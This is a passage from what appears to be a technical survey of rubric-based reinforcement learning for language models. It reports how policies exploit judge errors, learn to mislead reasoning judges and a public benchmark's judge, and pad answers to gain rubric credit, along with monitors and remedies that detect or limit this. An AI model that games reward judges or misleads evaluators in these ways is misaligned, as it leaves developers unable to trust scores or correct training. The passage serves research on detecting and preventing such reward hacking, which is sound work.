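Each row adds up to 100, apart from rounding, so the errors are shares of all verdicts. In the formula, $f$ is a share of the unmet criteria and $n$ is a share of the met criteria, so the conversion depends on how many criteria the answers truly met. If that was 30%, GPT-4o-mini's wrong acceptances in medicine, 10.3% of all verdicts, are divided by the 70% of criteria that were unmet, which gives an $f$ of about 0.15. The same method gives an $n$ of about 0.23. In science, $f$ is about 0.28 and $n$ about 0.15. If these rates stayed constant, each point of real improvement would still raise the reward by about 0.6 points, and even the weak judge would be usable for training.

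To see whether they stayed constant, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts every 25 steps. They looked at the criteria for which the policy had just gained credit. For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, with weight $w_{ik}$, let $N_{ik}$ be 1 if the training judge marks the criterion met now but did not do so 25 steps earlier. Let $R_{ik}$ be 1 if all three panel members mark it unmet now. Then

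$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik} N_{ik} R_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik} N_{ik}}.$$

If ten criteria of equal weight gain credit and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. These are the rates over the course of training:

| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

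Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. By the end, the weak judge was giving most of the new credit in both domains for criteria that the panel considered unmet. Under the strong judge, the two scores rose together.

This rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting new errors, because judging errors make up more of the credit that is still changing once real progress slows. But an outside test also suggests a loss of quality. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations graded by GPT-4.1, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain since the start of training. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The decline is small, and each setting had only one run. The policy trained with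 the weak judge also finished well above its starting point, so training with a flawed judge still improved it before judging errors began to dominate.

A more capable policy did not avoid the problem. With the weak medical judge, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters learned more than the 7-billion one and earned higher scores from the panel, but they gained undeserved credit at much the same rate. Their exploitation rates began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

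These results depend on the panel being right. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain, using an accuracy score that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, about the same as the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel members agreed with one another on more than 95% of verdicts, which may mean they share some mistakes, although human experts also disagree with one another about such verdicts.

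The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of the 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size:

| Type of failure | Share | Illustration from the blood-pressure question |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The criterion asks for tests of potassium and kidney function, and the answer mentions only the kidneys |
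| The judge treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning against combining the two drug families, and the answer merely recommends one of them |
| The judge accepts something related but less precise | 29.4% | The criterion asks for an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, and the answer recommends "medication for blood pressure" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The first type matches the "partial satisfaction" that Peng and colleagues found when frontier models judged fixed outputs. The judge's instructions already told it to reject an answer that met only part of a criterion, so a firmer instruction may not help much. Rubric writers could split some of these criteria into parts, but not a criterion like K-QA's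 "either but not both".

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that write out their reasoning before scoring give a safer reward. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge, with its scores from 0 to 9 standing in for true quality, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores on a large set of existing answers. Some of the small judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first, and most of these had first learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. They then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

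The table compares how closely each small judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed answers (100 means perfect agreement) with what happened to GPT-OSS-120B's scores when a policy trained against that judge:

| Small judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Gold-standard score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | rises, then falls |
| 14B, direct score, with rubrics | 89.7 | rises, then falls |
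| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | keeps rising |
| 4B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to learn from | 85.1 | rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | rises, then falls |

Policies exploited the direct-scoring judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A larger judge delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but neither a larger judge nor a penalty for drifting from the starting policy prevented the decline. Most of these policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge.

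Policies learned to exploit the direct-scoring judge even when it had rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the 14B judge had the rubric both while it learned to judge and while it scored the policy. Before the judge was trained, a rubric raised its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed answers from 41.7 to 60.9, which is consistent with the weak-judge argument. After training, a rubric raised agreement only from 87.8 to 89.7, the highest figure in the table. The 4B reasoning judge agreed less with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed answers, but policies trained against it kept improving on the gold-standard score.

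This is evidence against the weak-judge argument, but it covers only one way of using a rubric. The judge saw the rubric and gave each answer a single score, rather than a verdict on each criterion. Separate verdicts might have been harder to exploit, though the ones GPT-4o-mini gave in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs were still exploited.

Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with reasoning judges had reached very high scores by learning to mislead GPT-OSS-120B instead of writing better answers, and that changing the judge's instructions did not stop this. One of these policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, also misled GPT-4.1, the judge of a public benchmark, where it scored 89.6% on creative writing and outranked several frontier models of 2025. So the rising scores in the table don't show that reasoning judges train better policies. The small judges had learned from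 GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and may have inherited its weaknesses, so that a policy that learned to mislead them would also mislead GPT-OSS-120B.

GPT-OSS-120B is also the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, where the panel's scores rose along with the training reward. The two results don't necessarily conflict. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the sharp rise in scores came after 700 to 1,000 steps, while Mahmoud and colleagues stopped before step 500, although a step may not involve the same amount of training in both. Mahmoud and colleagues also had a panel of three models from different companies check the answers, but a panel is a better check only as long as the policy has not learned something that misleads all of its members.

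### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy, and it produced the better policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. It doesn't have to be large. On the fixed answers, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical and 90.8% of science verdicts, close to the 120B version, though the researchers did not train a policy with the 20B model. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so cheap judges have probably improved more than these experiments suggest.

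However, a judge's higher accuracy on fixed answers doesn't always carry over into training. Gupta and Joshi describe a maths judge that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They also describe an attempt to harden a judge by training it on examples that had fooled it. Over ten runs, the average number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42, but a fresh search then found new ways to fool the hardened judges, with success rates between 9% and 31%. A stronger judge also can't supply criteria missing from the rubric. After a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, frontier judges that saw no rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers.

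If exploitation sets in late, a developer can stop training before it does. The training reward gives no warning, since it peaks at or near the end of every run. A panel of frontier models would give one, but it is expensive to consult throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge at all. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt and have it write ten answers. They then compute how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the gap is

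$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right).$$

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it would write with it. Answers written with the rubric are a useful target because they are good. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, far higher than the policy ever scored without the rubric.

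Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Across three policy sizes under the weak medical judge, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak. Even the larger losses are modest, because the panel's scores mostly levelled off in these runs. The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

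Wang and colleagues tried a different warning system, a language-model agent that searches the training records. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and rewards at each step, but not the separate score from the unbiased judge. It compares early answers with late ones to infer what has changed and narrow down when the change began. With its best model, the agent detected exploitation in all six runs and dated the start to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read answers one at a time missed three of the six. Each run contained a single bias that the researchers had added, so the agent's task was easier than in an ordinary run with many weak biases.

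### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can keep exploiting the same judge's mistake partly because the rubric stays the same. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%, and computes the reward from the rest. The same criteria apply to every answer in a group, so the scores stay comparable. The change adds no calls to the judge.

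On average, dropout leaves the relative advantages of the answers unchanged, but it makes some of them noisier. Let $\delta_k$ be how far the verdict on criterion $k$ for one answer lies above the group's average, so that the answer's total lead is $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $d$, then

$$\mathrm{E}[u'] = (1-d)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u'] = d(1-d)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2,$$

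where $u'$ is the lead after dropout. Suppose two answers both lead by one point, and half the criteria drop out at each step. One answer owes its whole lead to a single criterion, while the other leads by 0.1 points on each of ten. Both keep half a point on average. But the first answer's lead is either one point or nothing, a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second's varies with a standard deviation of only about 0.16. Training should therefore make steadier progress towards answers that are better in many ways.

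Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation. The noise also affects an answer that actually meets one difficult criterion. If a style of writing raises the false-positive rate on every criterion, answers in that style get undeserved credit whichever criteria remain.

They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 20 times the price, to check the results on two other sets of prompts. Without dropout, the 8B medical policy's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The table gives Sonnet's average scores between steps 400 and 600, after the peak:

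| Policy | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout usually helped, and it helped more in science. At 60% dropout, the medical score fell slightly below that of the run without dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what matters. Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, so one copy of a requirement can survive when another is dropped. Removing similar criteria together improved the scores further in both domains and at every size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group lowered the medical score to 27.0%, from 28.2% without any intervention. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting puts extra pressure on the criteria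 the policy is learning to exploit.

But dropout mostly slows the decline and does little to raise the peak. In medicine, the 8B policy peaked at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped. In science, it peaked at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it, but still lost 16 points after the peak with dropout. Stopping the science run without dropout at its peak would give a policy that scores ten points higher than the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when nobody can tell where the peak is, and a signal such as the self-internalization gap may be more useful than dropout.

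### Training without a judge

Since a policy writes much better answers when it can see the rubric, the rubric can also serve as an instruction. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, use it this way and remove the judge from training altogether. They make two copies of the same model. The student sees only the prompt, while the teacher, whose weights stay fixed, sees the prompt and the rubric. The student writes an answer. At every token of that answer, the procedure compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to the next token, and it adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. For a prompt $q$ with rubric $R$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, training minimises

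$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}),\ \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid q, R, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, whereas this method gives each token a target of its own. Nobody decides whether the answer meets a criterion, so there are no application errors for the student to exploit.

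Rezaei and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO on four Qwen models, using GPT-4o-mini as the GRPO judge and GPT-5.4 to grade the results. The gains were about the same: self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, and GRPO raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. But GRPO needed about 1.0 million calls to the judge for each medical run and 1.6 million for each science run, while self-distillation needed none. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, GRPO nearly matched self-distillation in medicine (36.7% against 36.8%) and did better in science (39.2% against 35.9%). Good verdicts can therefore improve training beyond what the rubric alone achieves.

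The methods differed more in the accuracy of what the policies wrote. A language model listed and checked the medical claims in the answers of Qwen2.5-7B at the end of training:

| Training | Claims per answer | Share false or fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| GRPO with GPT-4o-mini | 38.4 | 45.1% |
| Self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% |

In an automatic check of medical facts, false claims rose from about 5 per answer to about 17 under GRPO and about 9 under self-distillation. The check can be wrong, and Rezaei and colleagues treat it only as supporting evidence. Self-distillation also made the answers less accurate, so the judge's errors may not be the only cause.

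The student can learn only what the fixed teacher shows it. Giving Qwen2.5-7B the rubrics for medical prompts raised its score from 33% to 78%. Across the four models, self-distillation passed on about 20% of such gains in medicine and 11% in science. Much of the rest may be impossible to pass on, because many criteria state facts specific to one prompt, and on a new prompt the student must already know the relevant facts. If the teacher can't meet a criterion even when given the rubric, its probabilities give the student little guidance on how to meet it. A judge could still reward the rare answer in which the policy meets the criterion by chance, if the judge recognises the success.

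## What a rubric leaves out, and what happens when the policy meets all of it

Every failure in the last section began with a wrong verdict, so a judge that never erred would have prevented them all. But even that judge would only check the criteria on the list. Suppose it scores two answers with the blood-pressure rubric from earlier, whose four criteria have a total weight of 2.9. One answer is sound but misses the optional criterion. The other meets all four criteria and then tells the patient to stop taking the drug once the readings look normal, which is bad advice because the pressure usually rises again. No criterion mentions stopping treatment. If the rubric had one, with a weight of 1.0, the order would change:

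| Answer | Score on the rubric | Score with the missing criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, misses the optional criterion | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Meets all four, tells the patient to stop | 1.00 | 0.74 |

A better judge can correct errors in applying the rubric, but if it keeps to the rubric, it will still miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, put a limit on how far omissions can mislead training. They divide everything that matters to quality into criteria in the rubric, with weights $w_E$, and criteria missing from it, with weights $w_I$. The lists $f_E$ and $f_I$ record with ones and zeros which of them an answer meets. True quality $U$ and the reward $R$ are then

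$$U = w_E \cdot f_E + w_I \cdot f_I, \qquad R = w_E \cdot f_E.$$

If $g_U$ is the update that training would make to the policy with true quality as the reward, and $g_R$ the update it makes with the rubric, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathrm{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}\ \lVert w_I \rVert_1.$$

The square root measures how strongly the probabilities of the policy's answers respond to an update, and the last factor is the total size of the missing weights. Adding a missing criterion to the rubric therefore lowers the limit. The limit is a worst case, and an omission does no harm if training doesn't change how often answers meet the missing criterion. An omission is most dangerous when meeting the listed criteria makes an answer more likely to fail the unlisted one.

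### A policy that wins with the rubric and loses without it

Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this in the medical policy they trained with their strong judge. They compared its answers to 500 prompts with the untrained model's. The three frontier models of the reference panel judged each pair with and without the prompt's rubric. Without the rubric, they saw each pair in both orders and rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall.

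Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The paper's counts for the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie give slightly higher figures, 86.3% and 82.2%. On 304 of those 432 prompts, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it. These are the average ratings without the rubric:

| Dimension | Untrained model | Trained policy |
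|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Each of the three judges individually also preferred the untrained model, on 68% to 73% of prompts.

Policies trained with the weak judge lost more. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. The strong judge's better verdicts therefore removed more than half of the loss in both fields, and the rubric is the most likely source of the rest. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the overall comparisons.

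### Criteria that ask for something to be there

To see what the rubrics rewarded, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what they ask the judge to check. *Presence-based* criteria require an answer to contain something. *Absence-based* criteria require it to be free of something, such as false statements. The last two columns give the share of each group's weight that the medical policy earned before and after training:

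| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Clear style or formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety notice, such as advice to see a doctor | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Keeping to a constraint, such as not inventing details | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
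| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Presence-based criteria (the first five rows) carry 90.2% of the weight, and absence-based criteria carry 8.6%. The largest gain was on safety notices, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer without additional medical knowledge. The researchers suggest that the weights are imbalanced because a rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer, but can hardly list every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

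During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt from different points in training, those that met more presence-based criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53), made more factual claims (0.44) and made more false ones (0.20). But the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met (−0.01). This fits a policy that makes more claims of about the same reliability, so longer answers contain more errors. If so, a policy that knew more medicine would add fewer errors by writing at length.

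Mahmoud and colleagues describe these results as correlational. They did not retrain the policy with a different balance of criteria, so they cannot show that the imbalance caused the loss. They name that experiment as a next step. They also trained only once in each setting, and every judge of overall quality was a language model.

The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The overall rating fell again, but by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. They consider this consistent with HealthBench's better balance. But the policy had trained on the other rubrics and the judges saw no rubric, so the balance of HealthBench's criteria can't explain the smaller fall. A more likely reason is that the policy's answers grew less on these prompts, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

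### Which judges to believe

The comparison shows a loss of quality only if judges without a rubric are the better guide. But those judges were also given criteria. Their instructions defined the five dimensions, two of which mark an answer down for padding. The correctness score depended on the number of errors, with 7 for none, 5 for one or two and 1 for five or more, so a long answer scores lower than a short one even if the same share of its claims is false. The judges were also told to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. So the experiment compares a specific rubric that hardly penalises length with a generic one that penalises it heavily.

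Judges without the rubric also lack the knowledge in it, so they may not notice when an answer leaves out a rare drug interaction. They could therefore undervalue a more complete answer, although here they did rate the trained policy higher on completeness.

On the other hand, counting errors makes sense in medicine. A patient who reads five false claims is worse off than one who reads a single false claim, even if the longer answer also contains more true claims. The three judges also came from different companies, and each rated the trained policy higher on completeness and lower on correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

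The same policy's score on the physicians' criteria in HealthBench rose from 0.21 to 0.32 during training, which suggests the opposite conclusion, and both standards are defensible. A blind comparison by doctors could settle whether training helped, but the researchers had human experts check verdicts on single criteria, not whole answers. The loss of conciseness is hard to dispute, and the extra false claims matter. Whether the policy became worse overall depends on how much a reader gains from the added detail.

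### When every answer earns full marks

At the end of training, the policy in that experiment earned only 42.7% of its rubrics' weight. But a policy can satisfy the whole rubric for one prompt long before it does so for the rest.

Suppose a policy samples eight answers to a prompt whose rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. If every answer meets every criterion, all eight score 1.0 and every advantage is zero, even if one answer is plainly the best.

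Now suppose the answers still meet every criterion, but the judge wrongly fails one answer on one of them:

| | Score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the wrong verdict | 0.9 | −0.0875 | −2.6 |
| Each of the other seven | 1.0 | +0.0125 | +0.4 |

One small mistake therefore pushes the policy strongly away from a perfect answer. With a hundred criteria instead of ten, the score would drop by only 0.01, but the advantages would be the same.

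Such mistakes can be common. Judging eight answers on ten criteria takes 80 verdicts. If the judge wrongly fails a met criterion only 1% of the time, about 55% of such groups will contain at least one wrong verdict.

Judging errors take over gradually as the policy approaches the ceiling. Consider again a judge that wrongly passes 20% of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 5% of met ones. The table shows how many of its "not met" verdicts are mistakes:

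| Criteria the policy truly meets | "Not met" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 86% |

A policy that meets 60% of its criteria loses marks mostly for real faults, but by the time it meets 99%, most of the marks it loses are grading errors. If these errors depend on wording, the policy can also learn to avoid them by rephrasing its answers without improving them.

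Individual criteria stop contributing to training before the whole rubric does. A criterion that all eight answers meet adds the same amount to every score, so GRPO cancels it out by subtracting the group's mean score. If the policy always meets eight of the ten criteria, the rubric works as if it had only two.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric that gives many good answers the same score fails where accuracy matters most, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*. Their argument starts from a known result about training with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $r$ is the reward, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

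$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Rank the starting policy's answers by true quality from 0 to 1, and suppose the reward shuffles this ranking in some way. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of the answer with reward $u$. The average true quality after training is then a weighted average of $q$, with weights $p$:

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, p(u)\, du, \qquad p(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}.$$

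The exponential gives most of the influence to answers near the top of the scale. With a $\beta$ of 0.02, a correct reward produces a policy whose average quality is 0.98, meaning its typical answer is better than 98% of what the starting policy wrote. Reversing the reward's order for the worse half of the answers leaves the average at 0.98, but reversing it for the better half drops the average to 0.52. A rubric that reaches its ceiling and gives the whole better half full marks lowers quality less than reversing that half does. The reward doesn't distinguish among those answers, so average quality is about 0.75.

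The formula assumes that training reaches the best possible policy, but real runs don't. It also leaves open how to write criteria for excellent answers that the policy rarely produces.

Zhang and colleagues took those answers from stronger models. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone, then revised it to tell two strong answers apart. In the fuller version, it revised the rubric four times, each time using the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric.

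In one prompt, a girl has chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc, and the task is to give the likely diagnosis. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both identified a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20 under the original rubric. The revised rubric added one criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and another for naming other nerves that might be affected. One answer then scored 25 out of 27 and the other 22. The answer that scored 22 explained how the infection spreads through veins without valves, but neither rubric has a criterion for that. So the winner of a close comparison can depend on which differences the model turns into criteria.

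The researchers used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. "Good" answers came from the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from 16 frontier models in the last row:

| Rubric | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
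| Revised with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Revised with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Revised with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Revised with four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Accuracy is how often the rubric picks the answer GPT-4.1 prefers. Ties count as wrong, so the first draft's 40.3% doesn't mean it was worse than random guessing. Win rate is how often GPT-4.1 prefers the trained policy's answer to the answer from Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

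Revision helped most with strong answers, as intended, and the trained policies improved with it. In finance, the win rate rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. Part of that gain may reflect GPT-4.1's preferences, because it both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. The researchers used the same model for both to avoid disagreement between the writer and the evaluator. The 5-point gain on HealthBench is more independent evidence, though HealthBench also gives most of its weight to the presence of content.

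In longer runs, policies trained on the first draft of a rubric, or on one revised with a single pair of answers, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on a rubric revised with four diverse pairs declined much later. These rubrics are harder to satisfy completely, but they stay fixed once training starts, and revising them requires answers from models much stronger than the policy.

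### Adding criteria during training

The OnlineRubrics method of Rezaei and colleagues revises the rubric at every training step. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from either the starting policy or the policy one step earlier. The model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones, and GPT-4.1-mini judges the answers on the longer list.

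The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts. The first column gives scores on held-out prompts with human-written rubrics only. The others are win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard:

| Training | Human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Fixed human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
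| With criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| With criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of answers added 8.6 points on AlpacaEval and 4.1 on Arena-Hard compared with fixed rubrics. In a separate run on expert science and maths prompts, they raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 36.2% to 38.1%. But on held-out human rubrics, criteria drawn from single answers did nearly as well.

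The adjusted column shows how much of this depends on length. Fixed human rubrics raised the ordinary AlpacaEval score by 16.4 points but did not raise the adjusted score, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubric training makes answers longer. Criteria from pairs raised the adjusted score by 2.4 points, perhaps because some of them targeted the problem directly, such as one rewarding a response that "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration".

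Comparing two answers reveals how they differ, but not which is right. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric only requires a mention of limewater turning milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the researchers call a desirable quality missing from the rubric. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that statement would reward an error. Nothing in the procedure would catch this, because o3-mini is instructed to base each criterion on one of the two answers and not on its own knowledge.

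Search results can provide such a check. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long answers with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads documents retrieved for each question and writes a set of criteria that stays in use throughout. At every training step, it then reads all the sampled answers and the material retrieved for each. It adds positive criteria for strengths or new facts that the rubric lacks, and negative ones for undesirable behaviour. For instance, if the policy starts to copy retrieved text word for word to improve its citation score, a negative criterion can penalise that. Because GPT-4.1 sees the results of several searches at once, it can use information that no single answer contains.

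New criteria would soon make the list too long, so the system drops any added criterion on which all the answers score the same and keeps those whose scores have the largest standard deviation. This can favour criteria that the judge marks almost at random, because their scores also vary widely. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers made the medical policy slightly worse.

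Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, with gains of 6.4 to 16.0 points on individual benchmarks. These gains reflect the whole training stage, which also rewarded correct formatting, searching and citations, so they don't measure how much evolving criteria add to a fixed rubric.

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does separate these effects. In one version, all the prompts in a field share one rubric, which the system reviews at every training step. GPT-OSS-120B examines the answers for signs of reward hacking and flaws in the rubric. GPT-5.1 summarises its reports, looks up records of earlier steps and decides what to change. It may tighten the rubric against a shortcut, raise the standard because the policy already meets the easier criteria, or leave the rubric alone. The records let it check whether a problem has come up before and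 whether an earlier change solved it.

The researchers compared this with three alternatives, using the same policy, data and amount of training:

| Rubric | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rubric, fixed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Revised during training, without records | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Final rubric, fixed from the start of a new run | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
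| Revised during training, with records | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

Revision with records gained 2.3 points on GPQA-Diamond over the first rubric. But a policy trained on the final rubric from the beginning gained 2.0 points, and it matched revision with records on HealthBench. On all seven of the paper's benchmarks, changing the rubric during training added at most 0.4 points over the final rubric alone. Repeated tests of the same policy had a standard deviation of about 1 point on GPQA-Diamond and HealthBench, so the differences between changing the rubric and using the final one throughout are too small to mean much.

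Most of the benefit therefore came from having a better rubric, not from changing it as the policy improved. Watching a policy train still helps find that rubric, since the final version was itself produced by a run. But these runs lasted at most 400 steps. In a longer run, the policy might meet every criterion in even the final rubric, and revising the rubric during training would then matter more.

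The version of AMARIS that revises without records gained 0.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, much less than the 1.9 that Rezaei and colleagues report for OnlineRubrics, which draws criteria from pairs. Among other differences, OnlineRubrics adds criteria to each prompt's own rubric, while this version of AMARIS edits one list for a whole field, and that list can't include the facts that a particular answer needs.

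In all three systems, a separate model writes the new criteria. Other methods have the policy write them for its own outputs.

### Counting errors instead of writing criteria

Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, drop the prompt-specific list. They argue that when many outputs are acceptable, it is easier to count what is wrong with an output than to list what a good one must contain. They tested this on virtual try-on, in which a model combines a photo of a person and a photo of a garment into an image of the person wearing it. For example, the sleeves can hang in various ways in an acceptable image, but sleeves of the wrong length are an error.

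Nobody writes new criteria here. The judge, GPT-5-mini, inspects each image for errors in five areas, including the fit of the garment, its colour and pattern, and whether the person's face has changed. It scores each area between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average. The researchers first had the judge list the errors so that a program could count them, but the lists varied too much for training. It worked better to have the judge count the errors without listing them and report only the scores and a short summary.

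They trained the same image model with three rewards and had GPT-5 count the remaining errors, giving more weight to serious ones. Lower figures are better:

| Reward | Garment photographed alone | Garment worn by another person |
|---|---|---|
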